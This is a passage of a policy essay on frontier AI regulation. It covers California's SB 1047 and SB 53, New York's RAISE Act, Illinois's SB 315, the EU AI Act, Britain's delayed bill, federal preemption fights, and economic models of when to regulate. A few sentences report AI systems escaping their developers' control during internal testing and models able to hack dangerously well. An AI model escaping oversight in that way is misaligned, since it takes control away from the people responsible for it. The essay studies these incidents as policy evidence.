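The comparison is imperfect because companies may have more reason to report software flaws than attackers' internet addresses. An address may be useless within days, whereas a serious flaw stays dangerous until somebody repairs it. But GovCIO Media's *Gold Eagle Aims to Bring ‘Machine Speed’ to Cyber Defense* likewise concludes that the clearinghouse depends on whether companies trust it enough to share what they find. They have reason to be careful, because a central store of unrepaired flaws would be valuable to any hacker who broke into it. Companies can also keep reporting flaws directly to the people who maintain the software. If a few AI developers supply most of GOLD EAGLE's reports, and one of them falls out with the administration as Anthropic did in February, a large share of the reports could stop.

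## Why have some governments passed binding rules?

A company can leave a voluntary program if it falls out with the government. A few governments have removed that option by making some duties compulsory, and fear of offending industry doesn't explain which ones. California passed the first US law on frontier AI even though most leading American developers have their headquarters there and the state's budget depends heavily on income tax from people who own technology shares. Britain has far fewer developers to offend, but its government hasn't passed the law it promised in 2024.

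### California's two bills

State senator Scott Wiener wrote both SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed on 29 September 2024, and SB 53, which Newsom signed exactly a year later. SB 1047 would have required developers to take specific precautions, while SB 53 mostly requires them to explain publicly which precautions they take. The table draws on the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), a staff analysis, and on the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*.

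| | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53 (signed) |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | Safety protocol, cybersecurity and the ability to shut the model down | No specific duty |
| Release | Banned if the model posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm | Allowed, with a published summary of risk assessments |
| Outside audit | Every year | Optional, but the developer must disclose how far outsiders were involved |
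| Incident reports | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in danger |
| Companies that rent out computing power | Must check whether customers plan to train a covered model | No duty |
| New state body | Board of Frontier Models | No regulator |
| Maximum penalty | 10% of the cost of the computing used in training, 30% for repeat violations | $1 million per violation |

SB 1047 was aimed at models that cost more than $100 million to train, so the maximum penalty for a first violation would usually have been at least $10 million. For a $1 billion model, it would have been $100 million, a hundred times the maximum under SB 53. These penalties would have applied only if the model caused harm or an imminent danger.

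Unlike the federal order of June 2026, SB 53 requires large developers to send the state's emergency services office a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from models they use internally. They must do this every three months, unless they tell the office that they will follow another reasonable schedule. The summaries are confidential, but through them the state can learn about a model that a company never plans to release.

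Wiener narrowed SB 53 further while it was in the legislature. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection lists more than ten changes that addressed opponents' objections. Wiener dropped compulsory audits that would have started in 2030, cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, and raised the revenue threshold for the heaviest duties from $100 million to $500 million. He also removed a clause that would have let the attorney general change which developers the law covers.

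The California Senate passed SB 53 by 37–0 in May 2025 (California Office of Senate Floor Analyses, *SB 53*, 2025), but it passed the final version by only 29–8 in September (LegiScan, *CA SB53*, 2025). The May version mainly dealt with protecting whistleblowers and planning a public computing cluster. Wiener added the duty to publish safety frameworks later, so the concessions didn't cause the drop in support.

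### What changed between the veto and the signature?

After the veto, Newsom asked three prominent academics to lead a study of frontier AI policy. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) recommended a "trust but verify" approach, with public disclosure, incident reporting, whistleblower protection and outside evaluations. It stated that it was not arguing for or against any bill. Newsom's office nevertheless presented SB 53 as building on the report and included praise from the study's three leaders in its announcement, *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California's world-leading artificial intelligence industry* (California Governor's Office, 2025).

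The report explains why SB 53 focuses on disclosure, but not why Wiener dropped compulsory audits, since it called third-party evaluation a key instrument. Committee staff attributed the removal of audits to opposition. The report was also politically useful to Newsom whatever it recommended, because a governor who follows a panel of experts can share the blame with them if the law turns out badly.

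Some companies had changed their position too. Anthropic had been lukewarm about SB 1047, but it endorsed SB 53 because the bill relied on disclosure instead of technical mandates. It also argued that without a law, competition could push developers to cut back their own safety and disclosure programs. *California Signed A Landmark AI Safety Law. What To Know About SB53* (Lima-Strong, 2025) reports that Meta called the law "a positive step" and OpenAI said it was pleased, though neither had campaigned for it. Trade groups whose members include some of these companies asked Newsom for a veto, and Industry Insider's *Newsom Signs Hot-Button AI Frontier Bill* describes a last-minute campaign costing millions. Because a company can praise a law while its trade group fights it, the companies' statements probably understate the opposition.

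Newsom couldn't run for governor again and was widely expected to run for president, so he had reason to want both the goodwill of technology donors and a safety law to talk about. When he vetoed SB 1047, he mentioned that California is home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies, and his office repeated the figure when he signed SB 53. The size of the local industry therefore can't by itself explain why he vetoed the first bill and signed the second, which was much less burdensome for that industry.

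But federal policy had changed as well. In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) pointed to guidance that the US AI Safety Institute was preparing, and argued that a California-only approach might be warranted if Congress didn't act. A year later, the Trump administration had canceled Biden's order on AI and renamed the institute, and Congress still hadn't acted. In *Governor Newsom's SB-53 Signing Message*, Newsom (2025) cited the lack of federal standards and encouraged legislators to align the law with any adopted later, without lowering its protections. He might have been more willing to sign a bill like SB 1047 by then, but the legislature didn't send him one.

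### New York: a governor rewrites a bill

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025. It would have banned the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. New York governors can agree to sign a bill on condition that legislators amend it the following year through a "chapter amendment". Lapowsky first reported, in *New York's governor is trying to turn the RAISE Act*, that Governor Kathy Hochul proposed in December to replace the bill's entire text with SB 53's.

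The sponsors, Alex Bores and state senator Andrew Gounardes, won some of it back. According to City & State's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs, but lawmakers still got some wins* (2025), developers will have 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, including one they only reasonably believe has happened. Safety plans must describe in detail how a developer handles each risk, not just how it "approaches" it. A new state office will oversee the law. But the final version dropped the ban on releasing unsafe models, cut the maximum penalties by 90%, and used annual revenue instead of computing cost to determine which companies the law covers. The revenue test leaves out a company with billions in venture capital but few sales, as well as some Chinese developers.

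The San Francisco Public Press, which strongly criticizes the deal, illustrates the change with the theft of a model's weights. Hackers who steal the weights can remove the model's safeguards and use it to plan an attack. The original act would have required the developer to report the theft within 72 hours, whether or not it had hurt anyone. The amended act requires a report only if the theft leads to death or injury, by which time a warning is much less useful.

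A simple bargaining model shows why Governor Hochul had more bargaining power than the legislature. Suppose a law's strictness is scored from 0 (no law) to 10 (the bill the legislature passed), and Hochul would most like a 4 and dislikes a law more the further it is from that. Having no law is 4 points from her ideal and the legislature's bill is 6 points from it, so she would rather veto the bill than sign it. The sponsors would rather have a 4 than no law, so they should accept a 4 if she offers it.

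A veto could also lose Hochul votes. If she counted that loss as more than 2 points, she would have signed the original bill. Between those extremes, both sides would prefer any law from 4 up to at least 8 to no law, and the law they agree on depends on which side is more afraid of the talks failing. The final law is close to SB 53, which suggests that the sponsors were more afraid. A poll had found that 84% of New Yorkers supported the RAISE Act, but if few of them would have voted on the issue, Hochul could hold out without losing many votes.

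Campaign money explains Hochul's choice less clearly than critics suggest. The San Francisco Public Press cites reports that she raised money in San Francisco with help from an investor and the head of a trade group that opposed the bill. But Bores had also co-hosted an October fundraiser for her that drew AI experts and engineers and raised nearly $250,000. A group backed by the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz spent more than $100,000 on advertisements against the bill in the weeks before her deadline. Hochul also had a respectable policy reason to copy California, since developers can follow two matching laws for little more than the cost of one.

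Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act on 19 December 2025, eight days after Trump's executive order against state AI laws. Signing let her say that New York would protect people from AI when the federal government wouldn't. For a Democrat seeking re-election in New York, defying Trump probably mattered more than the law's details, and she could do that about as well with a weak law as with a strong one.

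### Illinois adds the audits

Illinois's SB 315 is the only one of the three laws that requires outside audits. It passed the state House unanimously, and only five senators, all Republicans, voted against it (Dougherty, *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks*, 2026). Governor JB Pritzker signed it on 6 July 2026. The maximum penalties are $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, the same as in New York (Latham & Watkins, *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*, 2026).

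OpenAI and Anthropic both supported the bill. OpenAI still preferred federal rules, but one of its representatives told state senators in April that Illinois, California and New York could together create a "de facto national direction". Once a developer has published a safety framework for California, publishing much the same document for Illinois costs almost nothing. The main new expense was the audit, which is small for a company with billions in revenue. CSIS describes a possible "lock-in effect", in which the final version of SB 53 became the benchmark for later bills.

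No major frontier developer is based in Illinois, which may be why the audit clause survived there after failing in California. Complying with either law costs a developer the same, but a developer can threaten to move its headquarters out of a state only if it is based there. TechNet, a coalition of technology executives, objected that auditors would have to make subjective judgments without national standards, but legislators passed the clause.

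Another explanation is that Anthropic announced its Mythos model after California's debate but before Illinois's. Daniel Didech, the Illinois bill's House sponsor, mentioned the model when Pritzker signed the law. The Hugging Face breach can't have influenced the law, because it became public ten days after the signing.

The audit is also less demanding than it sounds. Scott Wisor of the Secure AI Project, who helped shape the bill, pointed out that the auditor only checks whether a company is following its own safety framework. A company could follow an inadequate framework and still release a dangerous model.

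### How frontier models got into the EU's AI Act

The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT. The draft regulated AI by its use, so software that screened job applicants would face strict duties and a simple chatbot would face very few. General-purpose models didn't fit this approach, since the same model can screen applicants and run a chatbot. In December 2022 the member states' governments proposed setting the rules for such systems later. The European Parliament's version of June 2023 added specific duties for the models themselves.

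This timing made the politics much easier than in the United States. European legislators could add rules on frontier AI to a large AI law that was already close to passing, so they didn't have to find support for a separate one. Most member states also had no frontier developer of their own, so the new duties would fall mainly on American companies, whose employees don't vote in European elections.

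The governments that did have promising developers pushed for weaker rules. In November 2023 France, Germany and Italy called for "mandatory self-regulation" through codes of conduct, with no penalties at first. France had Mistral, a start-up advised by a former French digital minister, and Germany had Aleph Alpha. American companies had lobbied the EU earlier. In 2022 OpenAI told officials that its general-purpose systems shouldn't count as high-risk in themselves, and the final act regulates them separately.

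Negotiators reached a compromise on the EU's AI Act in December 2023. Every developer of a general-purpose model must provide technical documentation and have a copyright policy. Only developers of the most capable models must also evaluate them, mitigate risks, report incidents and maintain cybersecurity. The act states those duties in broad terms and leaves the details to a voluntary code of practice. Companies that don't sign the code, such as Meta, still have to obey the act.

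Lobbying continued over the code. Industry argued that compulsory outside evaluation went beyond the act, while Yoshua Bengio, the AI researcher who chaired the working group on technical risk mitigation, said that companies shouldn't "grade their own homework". The final code requires outside evaluation unless the model is similar to one already considered safe or the developer can't find qualified evaluators.

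The EU's AI Act is less strict than Europe's reputation suggests. Experts told CSIS that even strong European supporters of AI safety would have found SB 1047 too burdensome at the time, and EU legislators never considered compulsory shutdown powers. An adviser to a political group in the European Parliament co-wrote the CSIS comparison and may want the act to look moderate, but the texts support the comparison. Leicht (2024), in *The End Of The Beginning For AI Policy*, adds that the act remained very unpopular in the member states that matter most for AI. Safety advocates had helped rescue the whole bill to save its rules on general-purpose models, and so made enemies of those who opposed other parts of it.

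The Commission has since retreated on other parts of the act. In July 2025, more than 40 European companies asked for a two-year pause, and in November the Commission proposed postponing the duties for high-risk uses, such as hiring and credit scoring, from August 2026 to as late as December 2027, or August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. The frontier-model duties, which had applied since August 2025, stayed on schedule. Many European businesses use AI for hiring or lending, but very few train a frontier model, so the frontier duties had fewer opponents in Europe.

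Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to enforce those duties. It can demand information from a developer, evaluate a model itself, order changes, and restrict or withdraw a model from the European market. It can also fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with revenue of €50 billion, the maximum fine is €1.5 billion, far more than California's $1 million. The European fine may deter less than its size suggests, however, if officials are reluctant to impose it on a large American company.

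### Britain's missing bill

In its 2024 election manifesto, Britain's Labour Party promised binding rules for "the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models". Labour won 411 of the 650 seats in the House of Commons, enough to pass almost any law, and repeated the commitment that July in the King's Speech, which sets out the government's plans. In December 2024, Leicht still listed Britain as the exception to a general retreat from AI safety policy.

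In February 2025 British newspapers reported that ministers were delaying the bill to avoid a clash with the new Trump administration and to keep AI companies investing in Britain. By June ministers were planning a broader bill that would also cover copyright, an issue that had set musicians and authors against technology companies, and they expected to need at least another year. Combining the two subjects may have made sense as policy, but it meant that a safety rule with few domestic opponents had to wait until the more contentious question of copyright was settled.

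Britain still had no frontier AI law in 2026, but its AI minister hasn't ruled one out, so the promise isn't quite dead.

Fear of losing investment and American goodwill explains Britain's delay in legislating better than public opinion or gridlock does. In a survey published in March 2025 by two British research institutes, 72% of respondents said that laws and regulation would make them more comfortable with AI, and Labour had the majority it needed to pass a law. Ministers could also reasonably argue that the AI Security Institute was already getting access to the models, and that a law might damage a good relationship with the companies. But successful voluntary testing reduces the pressure to legislate even though the companies might later stop cooperating.

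### Could Congress or the president stop the states?

Supporters of preemption argue that developers need one national standard. A developer sells the same model everywhere, so the strictest state can set the rules for the whole country. Industry fought SB 1047 partly for this reason, and *California's governor vetoes controversial AI safety bill* (Brice, 2024) describes the bill as a potential de facto national standard. About one American in nine lives in California, and the rest cannot vote for its lawmakers. Fifty different laws could also be expensive to follow, particularly for a company without a large legal department.

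The states reply that Congress hasn't offered a standard to replace theirs, so for now preemption would mean no rules. They can also point out that their frontier laws hardly conflict. The San Francisco Public Press estimates that the provisions New York took from California match the original by about 95%. The two states' deadlines for reporting incidents differ, but a developer that always reports within 72 hours satisfies both. A patchwork of state laws becomes a serious problem when one state requires something that another forbids, and the three frontier laws don't seem to do that. The patchwork argument is stronger against the hundreds of other AI bills that states consider each year, on subjects from hiring to chatbots.

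In May 2025 the House passed a budget bill by 215 votes to 214 that included a ten-year moratorium on enforcing state AI laws. The Senate's version tied the moratorium to federal money for broadband. Forty state attorneys general from both parties and 17 Republican governors objected. Marsha Blackburn, a Republican senator from Tennessee, which has a law protecting musicians from AI imitations, negotiated a five-year version with Ted Cruz and then abandoned it. On 1 July the Senate voted 99–1 to remove the moratorium.

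That vote makes the states look safer from the moratorium than they were. Once the deal had collapsed, the moratorium was going to fail, and senators who liked it had no reason to be on the losing side. Even Cruz, who supported it, voted to remove it. We don't know how many senators would have supported a five-year version, but it was certainly more than the one who voted against removal.

Republican leaders tried later that year to attach preemption to the annual defense bill and failed again. Trump then signed his executive order on 11 December, threatening states with lawsuits and lost funding. The threat didn't stop Hochul, who signed the RAISE Act the following week, or Pritzker, who signed SB 315 seven months later. It may have discouraged other states from trying to pass similar laws, but that would be much harder to detect.

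Efforts to preempt state AI laws and to pass federal safety rules have both failed because they need an act of Congress, which is easy to block. This protects developers from regulation when there are no state laws, but once a few large states have acted, it makes it hard for developers to get those laws overridden.

State laws therefore give the industry a reason to bargain. On 4 June 2026, Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan released a draft of the Great American AI Act. According to CSIS, it would impose frontier AI duties similar to the states' and preempt state laws on AI development for three years. Companies would get a single standard, and supporters of regulation would get federal duties they couldn't have won on their own. The value of that trade depends on how strong the federal duties are compared with the state laws they displace, and on what states would otherwise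 have done in those three years.

### What the cases have in common

| Case | Frontier developers based there | Party control | Public pressure | Cost to developers | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 1047 | Most of the leading US ones | Democratic | Broad support, low salience | High | Vetoed |
| California, SB 53 | Most of the leading US ones | Democratic | Broad support, low salience | Low | Signed |
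| New York, RAISE Act | None of the largest, but many investors and technology offices | Democratic | 84% support in a poll | High as passed, low as amended | Signed after a rewrite |
| Illinois, SB 315 | None of the largest | Democratic, with Republican votes | Debated soon after Mythos | Low, plus audits | Signed |
| European Union, AI Act | A few, mostly behind the frontier | No single party | Concern after ChatGPT | Moderate, with large possible fines | Passed, with details left to a code |
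| United Kingdom | Google DeepMind | Labour, large majority | 72% more comfortable with laws | Unknown, since no bill appeared | Delayed |
| United States, federal | All the leading US ones | Republican in 2025 and 2026 | Broad support, low salience | Varied between proposals | No frontier duties and no preemption |

Party control matters, but less than the three state laws suggest. Democrats ran every state in the table, yet one Democratic governor vetoed SB 1047 and another rewrote the RAISE Act. Britain's center-left government had more power than any of these state governments but passed no binding rules. Illinois Republicans voted overwhelmingly for compulsory audits while their party's president was trying to stop state AI laws.

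The burden on developers predicts the outcomes better. Every rule that passed was either close to what leading developers already did or vague enough for them to negotiate the details. No government in the table adopted a ban on releasing dangerous models or a compulsory shutdown switch over the industry's objections. But the light burden isn't an independent cause, because Wiener and Hochul made their laws less demanding after companies objected. The pattern could mean that developers can effectively veto any rule that would burden them heavily.

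Seven cases are too few to separate these explanations. Even if each of the table's four possible causes could only be high or low, there would be 16 combinations, and the table contains at most seven of them. The cases also influenced one another. New York and Illinois copied California, so the three states provide much less evidence than they would if each had reached nearly the same text separately. Many of the same companies, experts and advocacy groups also worked on both the American and European rules.

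The table also leaves out most of the places that passed no binding rules. Most other states with Democratic governors and legislatures have no frontier AI law, including some with hardly any AI industry to lobby against one. Their legislators may never have felt threatened by a developer's money, and may just have been busy or content to let California go first.

Michigan could provide a better test of the idea that large developers can veto expensive rules. Its pending bill, H.B. 4668, would also require outside audits, and its $5 million threshold for computing costs would cover cheaper models than the three state laws do. Michigan has no major frontier developer, and Republicans controlled one chamber of its legislature when the bill was introduced. If the bill passed with its audits and low threshold intact, despite the large developers' opposition, the idea would be much less plausible.

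## Is it better to regulate early or to wait until the rules can be designed well?

Legislators who pass a frontier AI law today are writing rules for models that don't exist yet. If they wait a few years, they will know much more about what the models do, but the industry may have become harder to regulate. The British scholar David Collingridge described this problem in 1980. He argued that early on, a society can still change a technology but knows too little about its harms to justify doing so. Genus and Stirling, in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, quote his conclusion that once the harms are apparent, "control has become costly and slow".

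*Social Control of Technological Risks*, a law review article, compares Collingridge's dilemma with about 40 years of experience and finds it real but often manageable. Governments let millions of dirty cars onto the roads before they began cleaning them up, but they eventually caught up, partly because the pollutants were familiar chemicals that regulators could measure whatever the engine's design. Nuclear power and aviation were harder to understand but easier to control, because a limited number of competent organizations ran them and engineers could build several layers of protection.

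According to the article, regulation is most difficult when a technology causes harm in new ways, when the harm depends on how people respond, or when the technology's capabilities are broad and poorly defined. Frontier AI fits all three descriptions, although it is easier to control because only a few companies train it. Regulating late works only if the damage is gradual and reversible, as with city smog. Nobody can recall model weights once people have copied them.

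### Does society learn by waiting or by using the technology?

Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, built a model of an economy whose industries can switch from an old technology to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may turn out to be disastrous. If it does, the industries that have switched suffer damage, and some of them can't switch back. People learn about the danger only as time passes, and each year without a disaster makes them more confident that none is coming. In the model, an industry should switch once:

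*extra output now > chance that disaster strikes now × chance of being unable to switch back × lasting loss if it can't*

In Acemoglu and Lensman's example, a new technology has a 20% chance of being dangerous. If it is, a disaster arrives after 20 years on average, does damage worth one to five times an industry's output, and leaves half the industries unable to switch back to the old technology. After 20 years without a disaster, the chance that the technology is dangerous has fallen to about 8%. If the new technology improves by 2.6% a year and the old one by 2%, the riskiest industry would then gain about 13% in output by switching, but its expected loss would be about six times that gain. The riskiest industry should therefore wait until about year 40 to switch.

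If the new technology improves by 3.8% a year, the riskiest industry should wait almost 60 years before switching to it. Faster improvement lengthens the wait because a more capable technology does more damage when it goes wrong. Faster growth also makes the distant future more valuable relative to the present, so a short delay matters less. But if a disaster would cost an industry less than the technology produces, faster improvement is a reason to switch sooner.

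A government that wants AI to be adopted slowly has to regulate early, because companies in Acemoglu and Lensman's model switch to it too soon when they bear only part of the damage. The government could tax the technology's use or keep it out of the most dangerous industries until the risk has fallen. Acemoglu and Lensman warn that their conclusions depend on the assumptions and that the true values are very uncertain, so the model's 40-year figure shouldn't be taken as a forecast.

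Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, argues that time alone does not reveal whether a technology is harmful. In his model, people find out only by using it. Suppose a technology brings benefits worth 1 in each of two periods, but has a 40% chance of also doing damage worth 3 in each. The expected result for one period is 1 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.2, so a government that could not learn from using the technology would reject it.

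If using the technology everywhere for one period would reveal whether it is safe, trying it is worthwhile only if the government can then stop. If it can, it expects to lose 0.2 in the first period but has a 60% chance of finding the technology safe and gaining 1 in the second, for a total expected gain of 0.4. If it can't, it expects to lose 0.2 in each period, or 0.4 in total.

Developers can learn about some of AI's effects by testing before release, but others are hard to learn about until people use the systems. Anthropic knew before releasing Mythos Preview that it could hack dangerously well, and OpenAI's models escaped during internal testing, although those tests harmed outsiders. A laboratory can't easily show what AI will do to schools. Gans notes that it might discourage students at first and later give them better ways to learn. Delaying release is therefore easier to defend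 for hacking and loss of control, which testers can partly study beforehand, than for effects that depend on how millions of people change their behavior. The state laws on frontier models mostly concern the risks that can be tested before release.

### Will developers tell regulators what they know?

Regulators could learn faster by asking developers, but *Regulating an Innovative Industry* (Callander and Li, 2024) explains why the answers may not help much. In their model, a regulator decides whether to allow a new technology. An established company already profits from the old one, while its challengers earn nothing unless the regulator approves the new one. A challenger will therefore recommend approval whenever it would profit, even if the technology is bad for society, so the regulator learns little from its recommendation.

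The established company's recommendation to approve a new product is more believable than a challenger's because it has profits to lose. But it recommends approval only if it expects to win the new market too. If every company is equally likely to have the best product, the established one has a 50% chance of winning against one challenger and a 10% chance against nine. More competition improves the best product but makes the regulator less likely to hear a believable case for allowing it. As the number of companies grows, a regulator who mainly wants to avoid harm approves almost nothing.

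Callander and Li apply this to FM radio. In the 1930s the American broadcaster RCA told regulators that FM would interfere with AM stations and with television. Regulators couldn't test these claims and restricted FM, which delayed its spread by well over a decade. RCA then profited from it.

In this model, the regulator blocks a technology until somebody makes a convincing case for it, whereas American developers can release an AI model unless a law stops them. An American regulator who can't tell good advice from bad will therefore usually err by allowing a dangerous AI model rather than by blocking a safe one.

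The model also covers only claims that companies can't prove. A government that runs its own tests or requires audits doesn't have to take a developer's word. Officials who spend five years listening to lobbyists may learn little, so the argument for waiting is much stronger if they collect evidence in the meantime.

### The race between learning and political power

Even if officials learn which rules would be best, the industry may by then be able to block them. Callander (2025), in *Regulating AI*, describes regulation as a race. When a technology is new, policymakers have the power to regulate it but don't know which rules would be best. Like Gans, Callander assumes that they learn by watching people use it. But wider use also makes the industry larger, and a larger industry can do more to influence elections and legislation.

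Callander argues that the ability to turn back, which Gans treated as fixed, shrinks as the industry grows. A trial that looked reversible when it began may therefore be irreversible by the time the results arrive. His example is the cryptocurrency industry, which became the largest political contributor in the 2024 US elections.

Political power can also hold back better technology. The first companies in a market can lobby for standards that suit their own products. Later companies know this and copy the established approach so that regulators can't use those standards against them. For example, if a rule required the safety tests that today's leading developers use, a company with a safer but unusual kind of model might have trouble passing them. Companies that conform for this reason gain nothing useful from it, unlike companies that stick with a method because practice has made them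 good at it.

Callander suggests two ways for policymakers to win the race. The first is for Congress to give an independent agency power over AI before the industry grows too strong. The Senate's 60-vote rule, which makes an AI law hard to pass, would then make the agency hard to abolish. The industry could still capture the agency, so Congress would have to choose its staff and powers carefully. The second is to stop market power from turning into political power, perhaps by keeping the richest parts of the industry separate from the parts that employ many people and have a popular message.

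Callander doesn't estimate how fast either side is moving. So far, AI developers haven't gained power as steadily as the argument predicts. He lists four sources of an industry's political strength: the votes of its workers and suppliers, public sympathy, money, and supporters in the right places. AI companies have a lot of money, but most voters expect AI to do harm, and the data centers that spread the industry across the country are unpopular with people who live near them. The companies have also spent millions opposing one another.

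Nat Purser told AP in December 2026 that she was more optimistic about federal rules than a year earlier, because the public had become more engaged and states were passing laws. Her institute supports compulsory audits, so she has an incentive to sound hopeful, but the midterm results are consistent with her view. The industry's strongest protection from regulation may be its effect on share prices and growth. Callander doesn't list this effect, and it will probably increase if the boom continues.

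### When is waiting worth it?

Suppose a well-designed rule would be worth 100 to the country and a hasty one 60, in any unit. Officials can pass the hasty rule now. If they wait for the better one, the country suffers harm worth 10 in the meantime, and the better rule may not pass. If *p* is its chance of passing, waiting is better only if:

*100p − 10 > 60*

The better rule therefore needs more than a 70% chance of passing. The table changes only the harm during the wait.

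| Harm during the wait | Chance of passing that the better rule must exceed |
|---|---|
| 0 | 60% |
| 10 | 70% |
| 20 | 80% |
| 30 | 90% |
| 40 or more | Waiting is never better |

These numbers are invented, but they help show where people disagree. Callander argues that *p* falls during the wait. People who fear sudden, irreversible damage expect the harm to be large, and people who doubt that officials understand AI think a hasty rule would be worth much less than 60. If it were worth only 20, for example, and waiting caused harm of 10, waiting would be better whenever the later rule had more than a 30% chance.

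The later rule might also be worth less than 100. AI changes so quickly that a carefully written law can be out of date when it takes effect, and the European Commission's 2021 proposal had no specific duties for the models behind ChatGPT. Political pressure can also distort what officials learn while they wait. *Social Control of Technological Risks* describes research on fisheries, where officials who are unsure how many fish can safely be caught tend to choose an optimistic number. Officials who are unsure how dangerous a profitable AI model is may be similarly optimistic.

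### Are laws made after a crisis worse?

Legislators who wait don't always use the time to design a better rule. They may do nothing until a disaster forces them to act, then write a law in a hurry. Researchers have closely studied one example, the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which Congress passed after accounting scandals at two large companies, Enron and WorldCom. The act created a board to oversee auditors and made companies disclose weaknesses in their systems for preventing fraud and accounting errors.

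Romano (2005), in *The Sarbanes-Oxley Act and the Making of Quack Corporate Governance*, calls the act emergency legislation. The stock market was falling, and the share of Americans with high confidence in big business had dropped from 28% to 20% in a year. The House passed a bill in April 2002, but the Senate didn't act until July, when the WorldCom scandal was in the news and the midterm elections were approaching. Businesses and accountants would normally have argued over the details, but the scandals had weakened them politically.

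Romano examined four of the act's requirements, including independent audit committees and limits on the consulting work that auditors could do for their clients. She argues that Congress ignored existing research suggesting they would bring investors little benefit. Another of the four, a ban on company loans to executives, began as a disclosure requirement. Senators changed it on the floor without debate.

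Reformers had been promoting independent audit committees and limits on consulting for years before the scandals gave them an opportunity to get these ideas through Congress. If legislators in a crisis mostly take proposals that are already available, the quality of an emergency AI law will depend a lot on what people have drafted beforehand.

The results of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act look better than the process that produced it, though how much better is unclear. *SOX after Ten Years* (Coates and Srinivasan, 2014) reviewed more than 120 studies and couldn't determine whether the act's benefits exceeded its costs. Financial reporting seems to have improved, but the evidence that the act caused this is weak. The act's direct costs were substantial and fell disproportionately on smaller companies. *Do Benefits of Sarbanes-Oxley Justify the Costs?* (Gates and Leuschner, 2007) also found qualified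 support for the view that the act hurt small firms at first.

The costs then fell, partly because regulators relaxed the most criticized requirement, that auditors check companies' internal controls. After the new board simplified its standard in 2007, most companies in a government survey reported saving 25% or more a year. In 2010, Congress permanently exempted companies worth less than $75 million from the audit requirement.

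Coates (2025), in *Testimony of John C. Coates IV*, defends the act more strongly. He cites a 2013 government survey in which 80% of companies thought the auditors' checks improved controls. Corrections to companies' published accounts also rose at first, as audits got better, and then fell. He claims that the record number of stock market listings in 2021 disproves any harm to new listings, but this argument is weaker, since there might have been even more without the act. Coates helped enforce the act as a senior official at the Securities and Exchange Commission, so he may be inclined to see it favorably. Brown (2006), in *Criticizing the Critics*, also defends the act, concluding that it improved how companies are run, but concedes that the drafting was uneven and that Congress didn't vet it in the usual way.

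One law can't show whether laws passed in a crisis are generally worse. Researchers would have to compare crisis laws with laws on similar subjects that legislators passed calmly, and those may not exist. From 1978 until 2002, a part-time board dominated by audit firms oversaw auditors, and according to Coates, a decade of worsening accounting hadn't led Congress to replace it. Without a crisis, Congress might not have passed a law at all.

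### Should Congress act now, wait or pause AI development?

Frazier and Rozenshtein applied the crisis argument to AI in May 2026, after Trump canceled the signing of his cybersecurity order. They expected a serious AI cyberattack eventually, and thought a White House without an orderly process would overreact under political pressure. They saw the alternative to well-considered regulation today as regulation that was "indiscriminate and panicked later". They were defending only a voluntary review, but the argument also applies to binding rules.

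Later events support the warning only in part. The sudden export ban on two Anthropic models in June looks like the sort of improvisation Frazier and Rozenshtein feared. But Trump had signed the order by then, so having a process under way didn't prevent the ban. The July breaches led to a voluntary accord but no act of Congress. A moderate crisis may therefore produce no binding rule, although an attack that shut down hospitals or banks might well produce one written in a panic.

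One argument for waiting is that officials may not yet know what to require. In December 2024 Leicht argued that safety advocates had tried to regulate dangers that mostly didn't exist yet. He said they had to describe frightening scenarios to win support, and when some of these didn't happen, officials became less likely to believe the next warning. He thought this had already happened with biological weapons, which officials had come to see as a more urgent danger than later evidence supported. Early rules also impose burdens immediately, while their benefits come later, and opponents who fight them learn how to organize for the next fight.

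Leicht wanted governments to build expert testing institutes first, because they attract much less opposition than regulation and can advise legislators when the dangers become clearer. He acknowledged that his argument would be less persuasive if AI became dangerous suddenly, without smaller incidents to serve as warnings.

Two years later, the argument is weaker for cybersecurity. Leicht's examples of future technology included models that could assist large cyberattacks and systems that could escape their users, and developers had both by the summer of 2026. The early fight over SB 1047 also didn't prevent California from passing SB 53 a year later, though opposition may have helped weaken it. But Leicht was right to expect some warning, since the July breaches did limited damage. His advice about institutes worked well in Britain. In the United States, the White House stopped CAISI from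 publishing its assessments, so an institute may need legal protection before legislators can rely on it.

Officials who don't know which safety measures to require can still require information. Coates argues that disclosure laws make overreaction less likely, because legislators tend to respond more harshly to a scandal when the misconduct was hidden. Reports under a disclosure law such as California's SB 53 could also help legislators design a better rule later. In the timing example, a law like this might be worth less than 60 by itself, but it would make waiting less wasteful. The law has to require the right information, though, and the Hugging Face breach arguably fell outside SB 53's definition of a reportable incident.

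Others would stop AI development while legislators catch up. In early December, a group called Irreplaceable launched a seven-figure campaign, modeled on the nuclear freeze campaign of the 1980s, to halt all frontier AI development. Its executive director, Phil Aroneanu, told AP that a pause would give slow-moving Congress time to write high-quality legislation. Senator Bernie Sanders wants to go further and permanently ban superintelligence.

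A pause would reduce the harm during the wait. If it cut the harm in the example from 10 to zero, the better rule would need a 60% chance of passing instead of 70%. A pause would also keep the industry from gaining strength while officials learned, which addresses Callander's concern. But it would delay the benefits of new models, and if those benefits were worth 10, the required chance would go back up to 70%. Officials would learn nothing from models that developers hadn't built, but they could learn a lot more about existing ones.

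The larger problem is that a compulsory national pause would almost certainly need an act of Congress too. A Congress that hasn't required even a month of testing is unlikely to stop the whole industry unless a disaster changes its mind, and then it would be writing the pause law in a hurry.

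## Can oversight be adopted quickly and corrected later?

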